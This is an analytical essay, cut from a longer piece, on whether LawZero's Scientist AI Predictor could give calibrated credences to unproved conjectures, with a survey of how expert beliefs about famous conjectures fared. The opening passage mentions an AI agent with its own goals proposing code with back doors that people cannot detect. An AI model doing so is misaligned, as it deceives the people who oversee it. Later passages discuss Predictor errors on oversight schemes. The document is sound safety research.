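Bengio and his co-authors also hope that the Scientist AI will help with alignment research. For example, they would like it to help determine whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, or whether this is impossible for fundamental reasons. If it is possible, they want to know how, and whether the assurance can be absolute or only probabilistic. They would rather not give this work to an AI agent with its own goals, because such an agent might propose code with back doors that people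 can't detect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise lists AI safety among the fields the system should speed up.

The question about superintelligent agents is too vague for the system to assign it a credence. But some parts can be made as precise as the toy claim about H and D, and a developer could ask the system about those.

### How theorems and conjectures enter the data

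Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build the current design around a single component called the Predictor. It takes a statement y and a context x, and returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. This number estimates P<sub>n</sub>(y | x), the probability an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign to y given x after seeing the n training records.

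Each record is either factual or a communication act. A factual record contains a measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proved statement. A communication act records only that a certain source made a claim. If one mathematician proves C and another writes that she believes D, the data will contain "C" and "this mathematician wrote in 2026 that D". Every record is true, so a refuted conjecture enters the data as the statement that it is false.

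Whether D is true is a latent variable, which means the data don't reveal it directly. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might account for each record. If a record reports a claim, these statements must include whether the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to give D a probability as part of explaining why the mathematician wrote it, since she may have seen good evidence for D or repeated a popular belief. This gives the Predictor practice with open conjectures, although no record establishes whether D is true.

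Somebody has to decide which statements count as proved. The main theorem in the 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate came with a proof but was false as stated. If the data had included it as a fact, the Predictor would have learned to treat it as true. This could also have affected its answers to unrelated questions. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a conditional probability is undefined when the context has probability zero, and then any answer satisfies the training objective. A false theorem has probability zero for a reasoner who knows all of mathematics. The 2026 paper allows for rare errors in the records and recommends data-quality checks and less confident answers. A stricter rule would accept only computer-checked proofs and treat all others as communication acts.

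### Why the target is 0 or 1

The 2026 paper calls a variable v deducible from an event E, such as the contents of the training data, if

$$P_0(E)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad P_0(v=1\mid E)\in\{0,1\},$$

where P₀ is the ideal reasoner's prior, its probabilities before seeing any data. The definition puts no limit on how long the deduction takes. If the prior respects arithmetic, the toy claim for questions of length 100 is therefore deducible, although nobody could ever finish the computation.

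The training target for a deducible claim is therefore 0 or 1, so a Predictor that answers 0.7 for the toy claim is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. By contrast, the data don't settle whether it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, so the target for that statement might be 0.4, and a Predictor that answers 0.4 has made no error. An intermediate answer to a deducible question always reflects limited computation. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called this "computational uncertainty", because more computing power reduces it and more data doesn't necessarily.

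Logical induction builds limited computation into its standard for good credences, which it treats as prices that efficient traders must not be able to exploit. Scientist AI's target is logically omniscient, but the Predictor can fall short of it. Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the shortfall to future work, so their theory doesn't determine whether 0.7 or 0.6 is the better credence for an open conjecture when computing power is limited.

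It is also unclear what would make the target consistent with arithmetic. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that their framework doesn't handle logical constraints natively. For example, it can't distinguish a causal model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one in which the pounds determine the kilograms. Possible worlds in the framework must satisfy the equations of their causal models but need not satisfy the laws of arithmetic, so the definition allows a world where "H wins at every length" is true and "H wins at length 100" is false.

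The prior would have to give all such worlds a probability of zero. The theorem of Mercier and colleagues implies that no computable function can do this for all of arithmetic. The 2026 paper limits the length of queries, so the number of possible questions is finite and a table of correct answers exists. But no general method can compute that table for every length limit. Bengio and his co-authors expect to need eventually a formalism that handles constraints better.

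### Convergence without calibration

The paper's main result about deducible statements, Proposition 4.16, concerns a confidence classifier, a cruder use of the Predictor that answers "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. According to the proposition, the Predictor's verdicts on deducible statements can approach those of the ideal reasoner, given enough data and computation, though the error rate may rise at times along the way. The proof requires the training objective to be zero only when every answer matches the ideal one, and assumes that enough computation will bring the objective to zero.

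This requirement on the objective doesn't ensure calibration before training gets there. Suppose there are ten open claims that the Predictor can't tell apart, and seven of them are true. It has to give them all the same number x. If the objective is the average squared error, the best choice is x = 0.7. If it is the average absolute error, the penalty is

$$0.7(1-x)+0.3x = 0.7-0.4x,$$

which is smallest at x = 1. Both objectives are zero only when every answer is right, so both meet the requirement. But the absolute error trains a Predictor to be certain of all ten claims, including the three false ones. Developers could choose squared error, which would give some reason to expect calibration on claims similar to those in the training data. Open conjectures may not be similar, since all the known answers come from claims that somebody managed to settle.

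Bengio and colleagues do address overconfidence, through a property they call epistemic caution. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if

$$Q>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P_n<1-\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q<\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P_n>\rho .$$

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails on a deducible claim if it assigns a probability above 0.95 when the claim is false or below 0.05 when the claim is true. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the fraction of queries on which it fails goes to zero as training continues. Ben, who gave every claim a probability of 0.5, would pass this test even if he knew nothing about the claims.

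A predictor can be cautious and converge to the truth, yet still be badly calibrated on the claims that matter. For example, given a long list of claims, half of them true, a predictor might work out more of the answers as its computing power grows but assign probability 0.9 to every claim it hasn't worked out yet.

| Claims the predictor has worked out | Brier score over all claims | Fraction true among claims at 0.9 |
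|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.041 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.0041 | 50% |

The Brier score improves a hundredfold, and the fraction of failures goes to zero for every ρ. But a developer needs a credence only for the claims that the predictor hasn't worked out, and for those a credence of 0.9 always corresponds to an actual frequency of 0.5.

The proof of epistemic caution is short. Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P<sub>n</sub>. Bengio and his co-authors assume that, on the queries people will ask, large gaps become vanishingly rare as training continues, so failures do too. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* asks whether anyone can enforce the condition of an earlier safety bound by Bengio and collaborators without assuming what the bound was supposed to establish. The same question applies here, because anyone who grants that the answers are almost always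 close to the ideal ones has already granted that they are rarely confident and wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over queries. Suppose users ask a million questions and the Predictor fails on 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If 200 of the questions are about oversight schemes, it could be confidently wrong about all 200. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that some rare queries may get overconfident answers, much as new experiments can overturn an established theory under untested conditions. Questions about a new oversight scheme are likely to be rare and to differ from most of the training data.

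The paper's safety theorem doesn't cover this case either. The theorem concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors, and LawZero lists one-off honest mistakes among its exclusions. An incorrect credence of 0.99 for a scheme that a lab then adopts would be such a mistake.

### Wider margins and abstention

Bengio and his co-authors respond to worries about limited computation mainly by saying that users can leave a margin for error and that the system can decline to answer when it is too uncertain. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that neural networks are "always going to make mistakes", so the system should also estimate how far to trust each answer.

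If the Predictor's error is at most δ and its answer is above 0.9 + δ, the ideal probability is above 0.9. This margin is useful for questions like the one about rain. For a deducible claim, however, the ideal probability is 0 or 1, so any reliable margin below 0.5 would settle the conjecture. For example, if the Predictor answers 0.7 and the error is at most 0.4, the ideal probability is at least 0.3, so it must be 1.

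Bengio and colleagues allow the margin to fail with some small probability β. Suppose that, for claims like this one, an answer of 0.7 has an error of at most 0.4 in nine cases out of ten. The error is 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so nine tenths of those claims are true, and the developer should use 0.9 as the credence, not 0.7. Whether that credence is calibrated depends on the estimate of β, which a developer would need a track record to check.

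The network may also have trouble detecting its own errors. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. A network that has found a mountain but not its exact peak makes small errors, which existing statistical methods can help to estimate. But it may have missed another mountain, and it can't rule this out without looking everywhere. For a conjecture, the missing mountain could be an idea that nobody has had yet, like the identity that rules out solutions to a³ + b³ = c³. Before anyone finds such an idea, the theories already found may all give the same wrong answer.

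Abstention makes sense for a guardrail, because blocking an action is usually the safe choice. It helps less when a developer has to choose between oversight schemes, because without a credence the developer may train its model under a worse scheme, or under none. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and notes that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

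### A proof sketch with five lemmas

The Predictor can take several steps to reach an answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Explainer could propose a proof sketch as a latent variable, and a good sketch might justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's immediate answer.

Suppose the immediate answer for a conjecture is 0.6. The Explainer then proposes five lemmas, L₁ to L₅, which together imply the conjecture. The Predictor gives each lemma a probability of 0.95, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The probability that the whole route works is

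$$P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_5\mid L_1,\dots,L_4)=0.95^5\approx0.77 .$$

The lemmas don't need to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier lemmas into account. The conjecture might also be true even if the sketch fails. If the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.4 in that case, the total is

$$0.77\times1+0.23\times0.4\approx0.86 .$$

The immediate answer of 0.6 is inconsistent with this. Training penalises such inconsistencies, which pushes the network to raise its immediate answer or lower its confidence in the lemmas.

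Small errors in the lemmas' probabilities compound. The route has a 0.59 chance of working if each lemma should have had a probability of 0.90, and a 0.95 chance if each should have had 0.99. A developer who relies on the 0.77 estimate is therefore trusting the Predictor to distinguish lemmas with a probability of 0.90 from those with a probability of 0.99.

Long arguments are more dangerous. Bengio et al. write that such an argument can't be plausible at each step and harmful in its conclusion "for free", because training penalises incoherent probabilities. But the penalty can be very small, as the obfuscated arguments from research on debate show. Suppose an argument has exactly one flaw among its 1,000 steps, equally likely to be at any of them. The correct probability that a step is sound, given that all earlier steps are, falls from 0.999 at the first step to 1/2 at the second-last and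 0 at the last, so the product is 0. A Predictor can give these probabilities only if it has established that there is a flaw. If it gives 0.999 at every step instead, it calculates a 37% chance that the argument is sound, and its score on the individual steps is barely worse.

### Averaging over several sketches

In practice, the system would estimate the 0.86 by drawing truth values for the five lemmas from the Predictor's own probabilities, finding the conjecture's probability given those values, and averaging the results over many samples. About 77% of the samples would give a probability of 1, and the rest would give 0.4. The Explainer can also propose other sketches for the system to average over.

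A perfectly coherent reasoner would gain nothing from the extra sketches, because each one divides up the same total probability in a different way and they would all lead to the same number. A real network isn't coherent, so four sketches might give 0.86, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.66, which average 0.75. If the sketches' errors are independent and equally large on average, averaging four of them halves the random error. The spread also shows how inconsistent the network's answers are. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the sketches share, for instance because they rely on the same false lemma.

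The system also has to combine the chances of different proof routes correctly. Suppose a second sketch has a 0.5 chance of working. The conjecture is true if either route works, and if the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89. Averaging the two routes' chances would give only (0.77 + 0.5)/2 ≈ 0.64, so finding another possible proof would lower the credence.

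In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed training the system to look for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty. If the system found mostly sketches of proofs and few of counterexamples, a network with limited computing power could become too confident that conjectures are true. ARC's heuristic estimator has the same weakness when someone else selects the arguments.

### Doubts about accuracy and a call for research

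Some critics doubt that the Predictor would become accurate at all. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system can't discover the right causal model from associations unless it also makes causal assumptions or takes actions. This objection is weak for pure mathematics, where there are no causes to identify and the data can include the results of computations. It matters more for whether a scheme would work in practice, which depends on how trained models and human judges behave.

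The same post argues that a formal language for describing reality may be impossible to construct. Scientist AI mostly avoids this problem by using statements in ordinary language, but the Predictor has to interpret them. Bengio and his co-authors want the Predictor to express any ambiguity as uncertainty. An intermediate probability for "this oversight scheme is sound" could therefore reflect doubt about the mathematics, the meaning of "sound", or both. A developer would do better to ask about the formal claim separately.

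The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked researchers to work on several of these problems in *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. One of the problems concerns generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025 for training the system. These networks learn to sample explanations in proportion to a score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would concentrate on the best-scoring ones. AISI points out that nobody knows an efficient way to measure how close a trained GFlowNet is to its target, because sampling from the target is itself hard. Without that measurement, it is difficult to know what margin of error to use.

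AISI also wants logical frameworks that break an AI system's reasoning into separate propositions and let people formalise them gradually. It asks for frameworks that support sound reasoning under logical uncertainty, without assuming logical omniscience. Scientist AI would need a similar framework to give an unproved theorem a principled credence between 0 and 1.

The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the Predictor but doesn't include a working system, so there are no credences on conjectures to score. In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to start with small models, and that the mathematical guarantees would require training from scratch. Mathematics would be convenient for testing such a model, because LawZero could train it only on records from before a certain date, ask it for credences on conjectures that mathematicians have settled since then, and compute its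 Brier score.

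## What mathematicians believed about famous conjectures before they were settled

Mathematicians have a track record on conjectures, which LawZero's Predictor lacks. They have published guesses for decades, and in 2026 AI systems settled an unusual number of the questions they had guessed about. An opinion is better evidence if it was written down before the result came out, because people who know an answer tend to remember having expected it.

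### Three polls on P versus NP

The best-documented opinions are about whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a yes answer in polynomial time, given a hint. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) collected 100 theorists' answers. William Gasarch repeated the poll in 2012 and 2019, and his *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019) presents the three results together.

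| Poll | Responses | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

The share of all respondents who answered P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%, which *Guess Which Way?* (2024) describes as increasing confidence. But the last column hardly changes. In 2002, 22 people offered no opinion. In 2019, Gasarch used an online form with boxes for yes and no, and everybody ticked one. Most of the apparent growth in confidence comes from the drop in undecided respondents, and the form may explain much of that drop.

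The share of people who favour an answer also isn't a credence. The 109 people who chose P ≠ NP in 2019 could each have been 55% sure or 99.9% sure. Aaronson wrote in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that he was about as confident of P ≠ NP as that a 500-foot marmoset from Venus wouldn't devour him the next day. Moshe Vardi had put nontrivial odds on P = NP in an earlier round of bets, but told Gasarch in 2002 that this was a protest vote. He had no deep intuition that the classes were equal, though he thought the evidence against it was weaker than most people believed.

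The answers depend heavily on who gives them. BPP is like P except that the computer may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. All 13 people who answered in 2012 thought that P = BPP, but only 65% of 94 did in 2019. Gasarch then separated the respondents he knew had thought seriously about P versus NP from the rest. Of these experts, 98% thought that P = BPP, compared with 60% of everyone else. Asked whether a computer can determine in polynomial time if two networks have the same structure, 70% of the experts said yes and 60% of the others said no.

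### Hearing that it is settled, but not how

Gasarch also asked those who believed P ≠ NP which way they would guess the problem had gone if three respected theorists told them it had been settled but didn't say how. Of 89 people, 72 stayed with P ≠ NP and 17 switched, as Gasarch would have.

Switching can be rational, for the same reason that a forecaster with credence 0.8 in ARC's conjecture reported 0.4. Suppose a is the chance that someone has found a proof by now if P ≠ NP, and b is the chance if P = NP. Given that a proof has been found, someone who started with credence 0.9 in P ≠ NP should switch to P = NP if b is more than nine times a. Many theorists thought b was much larger, since one clever algorithm would prove P = NP, while nobody had any idea how to prove P ≠ NP. Marius Zimand gave an extreme version of this view in 2002, predicting a proof within 10 years if P = NP and none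 for at least 100 years if P ≠ NP. Anyone who fully believed that should have become certain of P ≠ NP in 2012, because no proof had appeared.

The 80% who stayed may have held their belief less strongly than their choice suggests. Several respondents pointed out that the three theorists Gasarch named all believed P ≠ NP, so their excitement was a clue to the answer.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

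Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His method still works if the four entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the work by about 7, so ω ≤ log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807.

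*When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Gasarch, Computational Complexity blog, 2026) lists most of the later improvements. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) adds those from September 2026 onwards.

| Date | ω is at most |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 |
| 1990 | 2.376 |
| 2012 | 2.37286 |
| 2024 | 2.37134 |
| August 2026 | 2.37118 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 |
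| October 2026 | 2.25 |

Mathematicians usually expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be 2. Technical papers called this the common conjecture by 2014, and Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) treated 2 as the ideal. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" in it, and that he had been sceptical because he saw no strong argument on either side. He wrote this a day after learning the answer, so it is weaker evidence of what people believed than statements made beforehand, but his reason for scepticism holds up fairly well against the arguments of the time.

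One argument that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, equals 2 was that nobody could prove a lower bound that grows faster than n². The best result showed that at least about 2.5n² multiplications are necessary, which is consistent with an exponent of 2. But researchers can rarely prove strong lower bounds for any problem, so they would probably have failed here even if ω were greater than 2.

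Another was that the upper bound kept falling. It fell by only about 0.005 between 1990 and 2024, which could have meant that the true value was close. Theorists instead attributed the slow progress to the method behind all these improvements, having proved that broad generalisations of it could never get below about 2.308. A new method soon went well below 2.308, which confirmed their explanation but didn't show that the best method would reach 2.

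Another argument came from Gasarch, who suggested in October that an optimal value ought to be a "pretty number", which 2.371177 is not. His own example shows that this is weak evidence. The best efficient method for a version of the travelling salesman problem, from 1976, guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought 1.5, a pretty number, was optimal, but in 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved it by 1/10³⁶. Prettiness also gives no reason to favour 2 over 2.25, since both are pretty.

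OpenAI released the bound of 2.25 on October 6. Within weeks, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had extended the bound to every number system in which one can divide. Shpilka (2026) wrote out an explicit method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Amanov and his co-authors also showed that this kind of argument could not give a bound below 9/4. Like the earlier barrier at 2.308, this was a limit on a method, and a forecaster who had learned from the earlier one would have given it little weight.

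This time the barrier was real. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. If some algorithm had a smaller exponent, it could be used to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. For every n ≥ 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,000 that is about 2.8 million, while the answer has 1 million entries.

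If ω = 2 turned out to be false, a forecaster who had given it a credence of 0.9 would receive a Brier penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 0.5. Nobody seems to have published such a credence.

Experts were at least as wrong about whether anyone could prove a lower bound. Gasarch admitted in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it "never occurred" to him that someone would prove 2.25 optimal. Aaronson had never expected a proof of ω > 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. This matters for the 3 a.m. question because someone who thought a proof of ω > 2 impossible, and heard in mid-November only that the value of ω was now known, would have concluded with certainty that it was 2.

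### Hypotheses that failed by a small margin

October 2026 also brought down three assumptions that complexity theorists had used to show that other problems are hard. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple shape can come out true. It holds that for some c > 0 every algorithm needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. OpenAI published an algorithm whose time, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is at most a polynomial times

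$$2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)} .$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but that is enough to make the hypothesis false. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and 0.90n for a billion.

The 2019 questionnaire didn't include this hypothesis. Paul Beame commented that P ≠ NP could plausibly be true while a stronger version of the hypothesis was false, and suggested polling people on both versions. Gasarch said he would do so next time if reminded. Ken Regan, another respondent, guessed in 2002 that no algorithm for such formulas could bring the exponent below n divided by some power of log n. The new algorithm saves less than one factor of log n, so it is consistent with his guess.

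The other two assumptions failed by even less. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The hypotheses were that no algorithm improves on n² time for 3SUM, or n³ time for APSP, by any fixed power of n. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave algorithms running in n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 time. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves about 1% on a list of a million numbers.

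Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains an assessment that Gasarch drafted about two years earlier but posted only after the refutation. He called both hypotheses widely believed, and his main evidence was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. He had stronger evidence for P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for one hard problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Aaronson builds on the same fact in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. The known problems form two large groups, one easy and one apparently hard, with many links inside each group, and a single link between the groups would prove P = NP. Gasarch knew of only 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, and wished for a theorem linking it to a whole class, as there is for NP.

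Decades of failed attempts are decent evidence that no algorithm runs in n^1.5 time, but poor evidence that none runs in n^1.9992, because hardly anyone would have looked for or noticed such an algorithm. The toy claim about H also has an exact threshold. If a dishonest strategy limited H's chance of winning to 0.6666, the claim would be false, but a developer would have almost no reason to care.

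### Expectations that held

Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The determinant of an n-by-n matrix is a sum of products of its entries, some added and some subtracted, and it can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. Valiant conjectured that computing it takes more than a polynomial number of these operations. Since the late 1970s, theorists had regarded this as an easier problem to solve before P ≠ NP, and Aaronson's answers to Gasarch's 2011 questionnaire, published as the 2012 poll, suggested that a proof would need new mathematics.

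Anthropic and OpenAI both proved it on November 23, 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

$$e^{\,c(\ln n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

steps for some constant c > 0. Since the exponent on the right eventually passes every fixed number, this is more than any polynomial. The best known method takes around 2ⁿ steps, so the experts were right about the direction and the true cost is still unknown.

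The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the primes are spread. Computers had checked the first ten trillion solutions, and most number theorists believed it. John Littlewood, who had worked on it for much of his life, wrote in 1962 that he thought it was false. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic proved it in November 2026.

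Belief in L = RL, the claim that coin tosses never help a computer whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, wavered before it was proved. Gasarch predicted in Computational Complexity's *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (2011) that someone would prove it before his next poll. Nobody had by 2019, when he said it seemed harder than it had ten years earlier and added, "Maybe it's not true!" The claim was true, and OpenAI included a proof in a release on October 6, 2026. Fortnow described the release the next day in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A forecaster who had lowered a credence in L = RL because of the delay would have treated evidence about the claim's difficulty as evidence about its truth.

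The same release contained a proof of the unique games conjecture, which says that even approximate answers to a certain kind of puzzle are hard to find. This proof counts neither for nor against the experts, because Aaronson's map of NP had placed unique games among the few problems in the middle that nobody had managed to assign to either group.

### Geometry and algebra

Three conjectures from other parts of mathematics turned out to be false in 2026, and the word "conjecture" is a poor guide to whether people had expected them to be true.

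Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The best proven upper bound, about n^(4/3), was far higher, so the evidence for his conjecture was mainly that nobody had found a better arrangement than the grid, until an internal OpenAI model did in May.

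The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). It says that polynomials can also undo such a map if a certain determinant formed from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. Mathematicians had proved this for all polynomials of degree 2, and in two dimensions for degrees up to 100. By July there was a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking such a counterexample takes only a short calculation, but there are far too many polynomials to try them all, so earlier failures to find one were weak evidence for the conjecture.

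The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is the claim that any space which matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf, Scott Morrison and Kevin Walker wrote in 2010 that specialists believed it was false. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in December. Counting every refuted conjecture as a surprise would therefore misclassify this one.

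### Two older surprises

The Mertens conjecture shows how far numerical evidence can mislead. Give each whole number n a value μ(n). It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that for every x above 1

$$\Bigl|\sum_{n\le x}\mu(n)\Bigr| < \sqrt{x}.$$

Franz Mertens had checked his conjecture up to 10,000, and by 1979 computers had checked it to nearly 8 billion. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 by an indirect argument that produced no counterexample, and searches up to 10¹⁶ have not found one.

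ARC's presumption of independence correctly predicts that the Mertens conjecture, disproved in 1985, is false. If the +1 and −1 values of the Möbius function behaved like coin tosses, their sum up to x would exceed √x for some x with probability 1, which the conjecture rules out. Specialists also had reason to doubt the conjecture after 1942, when Albert Ingham showed that it would force unlikely coincidences among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, so the disproof was no great shock to those who had followed the theory. The conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, and large computations had supported both.

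The other case comes from interactive proofs, in which a computer with limited time questions an all-powerful prover it doesn't trust. Theorists generally expected these proofs to reach only a little beyond NP. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser added some formal evidence for this view. They constructed an artificial black box and showed that if every computer could consult it, some fairly simple statements would have no interactive proofs. Within two years Fortnow and three colleagues found interactive proofs for those statements without the black box, and Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class in the 2018 debate theorem. Fortnow and Sipser's result showed only that certain techniques couldn't succeed, much as the barrier at 2.308 did for matrix multiplication.

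### What the record can support

| Claim | Answer most experts favoured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 2 | True | False |
| Exponential time hypothesis | True, with some doubters | False |
| 3SUM hypothesis | True | False, by a tiny margin |
| APSP hypothesis | True | False, by a tiny margin |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | True |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | True |
| L = RL | True | True |
| Unique games conjecture | Divided | True |
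| Unit distance conjecture | True | False |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | Unclear | False |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | False | False |
| Mertens conjecture | True at first, doubtful after 1942 | False |
| IP = PSPACE | False | True |

The experts were right in four of the ten cases that had a clear favourite, which exclude unique games, the Jacobian conjecture and Mertens. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to the favoured answer each time would have a Brier score of (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/10 = 0.49, about twice as bad as Ben's 0.25 for always saying 0.5.

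That would be alarming if the ten cases were a fair sample, but they are famous, and several are famous because the answer was a surprise. Suppose experts are right about 90% of such questions, and that a surprising answer is k times as likely as an expected one to end up on a list like this. The share of correct guesses on the list is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1k},$$

which equals 0.4 when k is 13.5. That is a strong bias, though hardly an impossible one. The ten cases aren't independent either, as one algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Random samples of conjectures avoid the worst of this problem.

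The table also has no column for credences, because hardly anybody stated one. The nearest substitutes are bets, and most of those lack odds. In 2002 Stephen Fenner offered to bet $5,000 that P versus NP would stay open for 5 years, $1,000 for 10 years, $500 for 20 and $200 for 40. He would have won the first three. But he didn't say what the other side had to stake, so we can tell from the amounts that he was less sure about later dates, but not how sure he was about any of them.

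### Which way, and when

Like Fenner's bets, many forecasts about conjectures concern when they will be settled, and these forecasts have a poor record. Of the 79 people who gave Gasarch a date (or said "never") in 2002, 17 expected an answer to P versus NP before 2020. In the 1970s, Sipser bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold that the problem would be solved by the end of the century. After paying up, he moved his forecast to around 2025 but made no more bets. Richard Lipton guessed in 2011 that factoring whole numbers takes only polynomial time and that the public would learn of it in 2020, according to *Polls and Predictions and P=NP* (2011). No such announcement came that year.

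Some forecasters assume instead that a problem is equally likely to fall in any year, however long it has been open. If h is the half-life, the chance of an answer within t years is

$$1-2^{-t/h}.$$

Robert Tarjan estimated in 2002 that P versus NP had a half-life of 25 to 50 more years, but said he wouldn't bet on an answer before 2100. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a half-life in that range implies a 74% to 93% chance of an answer by then. Fortnow joked in 2019 that with a constant rate he would always say "50 years in the future".

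The research group AI Impacts estimated from a collection of notable conjectures that an open conjecture has a half-life of about 117 years, or a roughly 0.6% chance of being settled each year. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020) argued that P versus NP had already been open too long for data on other conjectures to help predict when it would be settled. The rate has since changed. OpenAI's October release settled 372 problems, a little under 10% of those it had given its model. At 0.6% per year, settling 10% of a list would take almost 18 years. A few people had foreseen this, including Ryan Krusinga, who told Gasarch in 2019 that P versus NP would be settled sooner than people thought because artificial mathematicians would become good enough to help.

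A jump in the rate makes old forecasts of dates useless, but not old forecasts of direction. Forecasters can get one right and the other wrong, as Gasarch did with L = RL. The proof that ω = 9/4 covers algorithms that add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers, but leaves open whether circuits working on single bits could do better. Gasarch made both kinds of forecast about this question on November 29, writing that "good money" was on the circuits not doing better and on nobody proving it for a long time. He advised waiting 35 days on the second forecast.

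Most prediction markets on conjectures mix the two questions. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if someone proves a claim by 2030 costs 18 cents, and one that pays $1 if someone refutes it by then costs 2 cents. Traders then put the chance of an answer by 2030 at 20%, and their credence that the claim is true, given such an answer, is 18/20 = 0.9. That answers Gasarch's 3 a.m. question, but to get a credence in the claim itself, a developer would also have to estimate how much easier it is to prove the claim if it is true than to refute it if it is false.

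## Random samples of conjectures: how many turn out true

A random sample of conjectures avoids the bias of studying famous ones, but it used to be of little use because most of its conjectures would have stayed open for decades. In 2026, AI systems became good enough at research mathematics to settle a large part of such a sample within weeks.

### Two hundred conjectures from recent papers

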